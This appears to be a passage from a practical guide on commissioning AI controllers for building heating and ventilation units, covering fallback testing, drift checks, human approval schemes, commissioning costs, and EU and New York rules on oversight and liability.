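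Bounded control can begin in working hours, with someone on site and a narrower temperature range, perhaps 15–18°C. The engineer widens the range after a few weeks without problems. Nights and holidays come later because a fault could go unnoticed for longer. If the handover takes place in May, the software has not yet run in frost or a heatwave, so the engineer should check it closely again in the first cold week and the first hot one. The test-room controller at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, failed on hot days. The length of each stage is a matter of engineering judgement, and a hospital would need longer stages than a school.

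### Fallback and lost communication

Control software can cause harm when it stops communicating. If it sets the supply air to 20°C at 6 a.m. and then loses its connection, the setpoint stays at 20°C, and by noon the classrooms are too hot, although every device is following its command. A common protection is a heartbeat, a counter that the software increases every minute. If the counter hasn't changed for five minutes, the local controller returns to the conventional setpoint.

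The way a communication system handles commands can prevent the conventional schedule from taking over when the AI software stops. In BACnet, a widely used protocol for building controls, each command has one of 16 priority levels. The controller follows the active command with the highest priority, and that command normally stays active until something clears it. If an installer lets the AI software write at the level reserved for manual commands, its last setpoint can block the conventional schedule long after the software has stopped. The engineer should give the software a lower priority than operators and safety functions, and confirm that the local controller clears the software's commands after a timeout.

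To test the fallback, the engineer unplugs the network cable, then reconnects it and stops the AI program, and finally restarts the local controller as if after a power cut. Each time, the engineer records how long the unit takes to return to conventional control. A frozen data feed needs its own test because the heartbeat won't detect it. The software may keep running and increasing the heartbeat counter while acting on yesterday's outdoor temperature, so a separate rule has to check how old the readings are.

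When the connection returns, the software shouldn't take over immediately, because its recent data have a gap. The engineer can require an hour of good readings or an operator's approval first. In a large building, the units should change over one at a time to prevent a surge in demand.

The conventional control sequence can develop faults while nobody is using it. Running it for one ordinary day a month tests the fallback, gives operators some practice and provides a baseline for measuring the AI's energy savings, although the building loses those savings for the day.

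### Drift and repeat visits

Between visits, software can check for gradual changes. At 3 a.m., when the building is empty, it can close the outdoor damper and compare the mixed-air and return-air temperatures. If the gap grows from 0.2°C to 1°C over a year, a technician should inspect the sensors and the damper. The energy manager can also track the average error in predicted room temperature. If the error is normally below 0.3°C but stays at 0.8°C for three weeks, something in the building has probably changed.

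After some events, the engineer has to visit again without waiting for such evidence, but does not need to repeat the whole procedure. After a retrofit, such as new windows, the engineer has to retrain the model and run it in shadow mode again. If a classroom becomes a computer laboratory, the engineer has to review the limits as well as the model, because the room now needs cooling in winter. After a sensor recalibration, the engineer checks the model against the corrected readings but does not need to test the dampers again.

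A software update calls for another fallback test, first on a single unit. The bug in Nest's thermostats stayed hidden for about two weeks, so a one-day trial would have missed it. Rolling out an update over several weeks limits how many buildings such a bug can affect.

The intervals below are starting points for the example unit:

| Check | Qualified person | Timing | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
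| Points match devices | Controls engineer and technician | Before data collection; after rewiring | Signed list of points and ranges |
| Sensor accuracy | Technician or commissioning agent | First visit; then yearly | Both readings and the reference instrument's certificate |
| Dampers, valves and frost protection | Commissioning agent | First visit; after repairs; frost protection every autumn | Commanded and observed positions |
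| Limits | Facility operator and controls engineer | Before shadow mode; after a change of use | Dated list and results of test commands |
| Proposed actions | Controls engineer and operator | Before each increase in authority | Proposals, decisions and reasons |
| Fallback | Controls engineer, with operator present | Before bounded control; yearly; after updates | Time to fallback and alarm log |
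| Drift | Energy manager | Weekly | Error charts and action taken |

### What commissioning costs and saves

The best cost figures come from ordinary commissioning, without AI control. Crowe, Mills and colleagues, in *Building Commissioning Costs and Savings Across Three Decades*, combined data from 1,185 projects covering 1,482 North American buildings. In existing buildings, the median project cost $2.84 per square metre, including repairs, cut energy use by 6.4%, and paid for itself in 1.7 years. The middle half of projects saved between 3.4% and 12.4% of energy use.

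At the median price, commissioning a building of 10,000 square metres would cost $28,400. Smaller buildings cost more per square metre to commission. The middle half of projects cost $4.58–12.23 per square metre for buildings under 5,000 square metres, compared with $0.95–2.23 for buildings over 40,000.

| Type of project in existing buildings | Median energy saving | Median cost per m² | Median payback |
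|---|---|---|---|
| Run through a utility programme | 5% | $2.65 | not given here |
| Utility programme with added meters and diagnostic software | 9% | $15.57 | 3.2 years |
| Outside utility programmes | 14% | $2.57 | 1.1 years |

The 5% figure is the most cautious guide. The two utilities that supplied most of the newer data on existing buildings included every project from a certain period, and utility programmes review the calculations. Outside these programmes, scrutiny of the savings varies, and the projects are often broader in scope. Projects that added meters and software had larger savings than ordinary utility projects but cost almost six times as much.

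Commissioning a new building cost a median of $11.08 per square metre, or 0.37% of the construction cost. The reported energy saving of 13% is based on only seven projects. Owners of new buildings often have other reasons to pay for commissioning, such as finding design mistakes before construction is finished.

None of these percentages measures the benefit of checking an AI controller. Crowe and colleagues had details of 3,695 improvements from two utility programmes, and 95% of them were changes to schedules, setpoints, control sequences and similar settings. Calibration and mechanical repairs were not among the five most common types, perhaps because maintenance staff did them separately or the programmes gave no credit for them. An AI controller also improves schedules and setpoints, so an owner can't add the 6.4% to the saving expected from AI. The study's costs also leave out shadow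 mode, software limits and tests of the AI's fallback.

### Which checks software can take over

Naming points is well suited to automation. A program can infer from the label "AHU7_MAT" and the pattern of readings that a point is the mixed-air temperature of unit 7. A language model can do the same with inconsistent labels from several installers. But a plausible name doesn't prove that the wire leads to the right sensor. The software can get stronger evidence by moving unit 7's damper at night and checking that unit 7's mixed-air reading responds and unit 8's does not.

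The nightly damper test can be part of a longer self-test that also opens and closes the valves. Suppose a site has 100 units and testing each one manually takes two hours, or 200 hours in total. If the self-tests flag 15 units, a technician can manually test those, plus five that passed to check whether the self-test is missing faults. This takes 40 hours.

Self-tests can miss some faults. On a mild day, moving the damper hardly changes the temperature reading, so a fault may not show. If every sensor in the unit reads 1°C high, their readings will match and the unit will pass. The software can also detect that a damper has no effect, but it cannot distinguish a slipped linkage from a jammed blade. These gaps are narrow enough that most units could do without a full manual test every year, provided someone still compares a few sensors with an independent instrument.

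### Approving actions, limits or exceptions

An owner can organise human approval in several ways, with very different workloads. Approving all 288 daily actions of the example unit at 30 seconds each would take 2.4 hours a day, so ten units would need someone at the screen around the clock. Google's operators found a similar routine too laborious, and people's attention fades when nearly every action is acceptable. The BMS would also show an operator the same wrong readings that the software uses. Individual approval makes sense for rare actions with serious consequences, such as shutting down a unit that serves an operating theatre.

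Approving limits takes perhaps a day at the start and a few hours each season. The software can then act as often as necessary. But an action can be within every limit and still be wrong. In the example, supplying 20°C air is allowed, but supplying it through a hot afternoon would overheat the classrooms. This arrangement therefore depends on complete limits and on someone checking the results.

In review by exception, the software acts within its limits but refers unusual or uncertain actions to a person. If 1% of actions qualify, ten units produce about 29 cases a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 2.4 hours, though many will have the same cause. The main weakness is that the rule for selecting cases can miss faults. If a mixed-air sensor reads 1°C high, for example, the software may assign high confidence to every action and refer none of them.

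Reviewing a random sample of ordinary actions can help catch a faulty sensor, because the fault affects nearly all of them. Even five a week would probably include some bad actions. But the reviewer will recognise them only by comparing the sensor reading with an independent measurement, not by looking at the BMS again. For the example unit, the sensible combination is to set limits on all actions, require individual approval for a shutdown during occupied hours, and review exceptions weekly along with a few random cases.

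### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight in detail, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, usually the developer or vendor, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

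Human oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action of a heating controller, so agreed limits, monitoring and a working stop function could satisfy it.

The deployer, here the building owner or heating utility, has separate duties under *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep automatic logs for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The duty on input data comes closest to requiring sensor checks, but Article 26 does not specify calibration or a site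 visit.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The criticism applies well to building operation, because a vendor can warn about automation bias in a manual, but the operator's employer decides whether one person watches five units or 500. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring support for the people in charge, though it sets no staffing level.

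### Whether a controller is a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of heating, gas, water and electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out the conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines. The software must be a safety component and serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity.

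The AI controller of an ordinary office or school will almost never meet these conditions. For heating, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refer to operators of district heating and cooling, not to the heating plant of a single building. Data-centre services and demand response are also listed, but the software must still be a safety component and its user must be a designated critical entity.

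Whether district heating software counts as a safety component depends on what it does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar functions, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Software that shuts a boiler down when the pressure becomes dangerous is clearly a safety component, but software that only recommends a cheaper water temperature, which an operator can ignore, is probably not.

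Software that automatically lowers the network's temperature to save fuel is a difficult case. If it failed in January and thousands of homes went cold, frail residents would be in danger, so the exception in the amended Act could apply. The draft guidelines, written in May before the amendment, suggest that such software would be excluded. They exclude systems that merely optimise efficiency or cost, and their test is whether the software directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

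The outcome in such a case can depend on whether there is a backup, because under the European Commission's draft, providers should consider whether another system could prevent the harm. If an independent controller restores the water temperature before any home gets cold, the optimiser's failure endangers nobody. To rely on this argument, a utility needs records showing that the backup works.

The draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under the high-risk uses in Annex III. It can only help support a narrow exemption, such as the one for preparatory tasks. Yet some of the European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with this. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, software that detects anomalies in the electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk. The Commission treats similar software as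 outside the category if a human operator checks the anomalies and the software only enriches the decision.

Software that forecasts energy demand for grid optimisation is not high-risk if other systems handle safety, and neither is predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline whose safety systems remain independent. An AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be legally binding, but authorities will use them as a starting point.

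AI can also be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some gas appliances. The July amendment moved machinery to a separate list, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI in machinery. Safety rules for that AI will come through the machinery legislation. Software that only chooses setpoints for a chiller will usually not be high-risk on this basis either.

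### When the rules apply

Under the European Union's amendment, the duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products. A system already in service by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A municipal heating utility may therefore face a different deadline from a private one if it counts as a public authority.

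In ordinary buildings, providers and deployers of AI systems must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them. The amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A short course on the controller's limits and stop function might be enough, so this duty is much weaker than requiring a qualified engineer to check the unit.

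### Building automation, inspections and energy auditors

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1275* (2024) on the energy performance of buildings requires member states to set rules for building automation. According to Carnero Melero, writing for the European HVAC federation REHVA, non-residential buildings with heating or cooling systems above 290 kW needed automation by 31 December 2024, and those above 70 kW need it by the end of 2029. The rules apply where automation is technically and economically feasible.

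Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems above 70 kW also need an inspection at least every five years, and those above 290 kW at least every three, according to Tennaxia's *Recast of the Energy Performance of Buildings Directive*. Tennaxia adds that building automation had to be able to monitor indoor environmental quality by 29 May 2026. Measuring air quality makes it easier to detect when an AI controller is saving energy by reducing fresh air.

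The directive exempts buildings whose automation meets its requirements from regular inspections, so EU law allows continuous monitoring to replace periodic visits. That is reasonable for faults visible in the data, but automation that complies on paper may still have a mislabelled sensor. iTeh Standards' *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements* describes a European checklist for verifying compliance, which includes declarations by building owners, whose reliability depends on the checks behind them.

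The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) on energy efficiency gives qualified energy auditors a role. Its requirements depend on a company's average annual energy use, according to a summary by DNV, a certification company. A company that uses more than 10 terajoules (about 2.8 GWh) needs either an energy audit or an energy management system. Above 85 terajoules (about 23.6 GWh), it must have an independently certified management system by 11 October 2027.

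The same directive requires member states to make qualification or certification schemes available for energy auditors. An auditor examines how a company uses energy and where it could save. The audit may show, for example, that the air-handling unit runs all night. The directive doesn't require the auditor to test an AI model or unplug its network cable, so an owner who wants those tests has to ask for them.

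### New York's rule and the technical standards

New York City's Local Law 87 is more specific about physical checks. It requires owners of buildings larger than 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) to have an energy audit and retro-commissioning every ten years. The work includes checking that sensors are calibrated and that control sequences suit the building. These checks are much closer to the first steps for the example unit than anything in the AI Act. But a sensor can drift a long way in ten years, and the law doesn't cover handing control to AI in stages.

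Technical standards fill some of the gaps. ASHRAE's Standard 202 describes the commissioning process, from the owner's requirements to the final records, and its Guideline 36 provides control sequences that can serve as the fallback. ISO 52120-1 classifies building automation functions by their contribution to energy performance. ISO 50001 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation manages energy and AI respectively. A vendor can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone having tested the equipment its AI controls in a particular building.

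Standards generally bind an owner or vendor only if a law or contract refers to them. An owner buying AI control can therefore put the relevant standard in the contract, along with the fallback test, the agreed limits and the right to see the logs.

### Who pays when the software causes damage

If the software opens the outdoor damper on a freezing night and a water coil bursts and floods the classrooms, the owner's claim against the vendor will depend mainly on the contract and on national law about fault. The AI Act imposes duties and penalties but gives the owner no general right to compensation from the vendor, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability, sometimes at the annual fee, which may be far less than the repair bill.

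Injured people have stronger rights under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. The developer can also be liable for a defective update. The directive covers damage to private property but not to property used only for professional purposes, so a resident could claim for ruined furniture, but a school would need another legal basis to claim for its desks. It doesn't cover wasted energy alone, which is a matter for the contract.

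The frost thermostat should have closed the damper whatever the software commanded. If the installer wired it wrongly, or the owner disabled it after repeated false alarms, they may have to share the loss with the vendor. An operator's approval doesn't automatically release the vendor from liability, particularly if the software displayed a wrong temperature or gave the operator only 30 seconds to decide.

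The outcome will then depend on the command log, the version of the limits in force that night, and the last test of the frost thermostat. The six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems may be too short, because a dispute can begin years later. The owner should keep them at least until the legal deadline for claims has passed.
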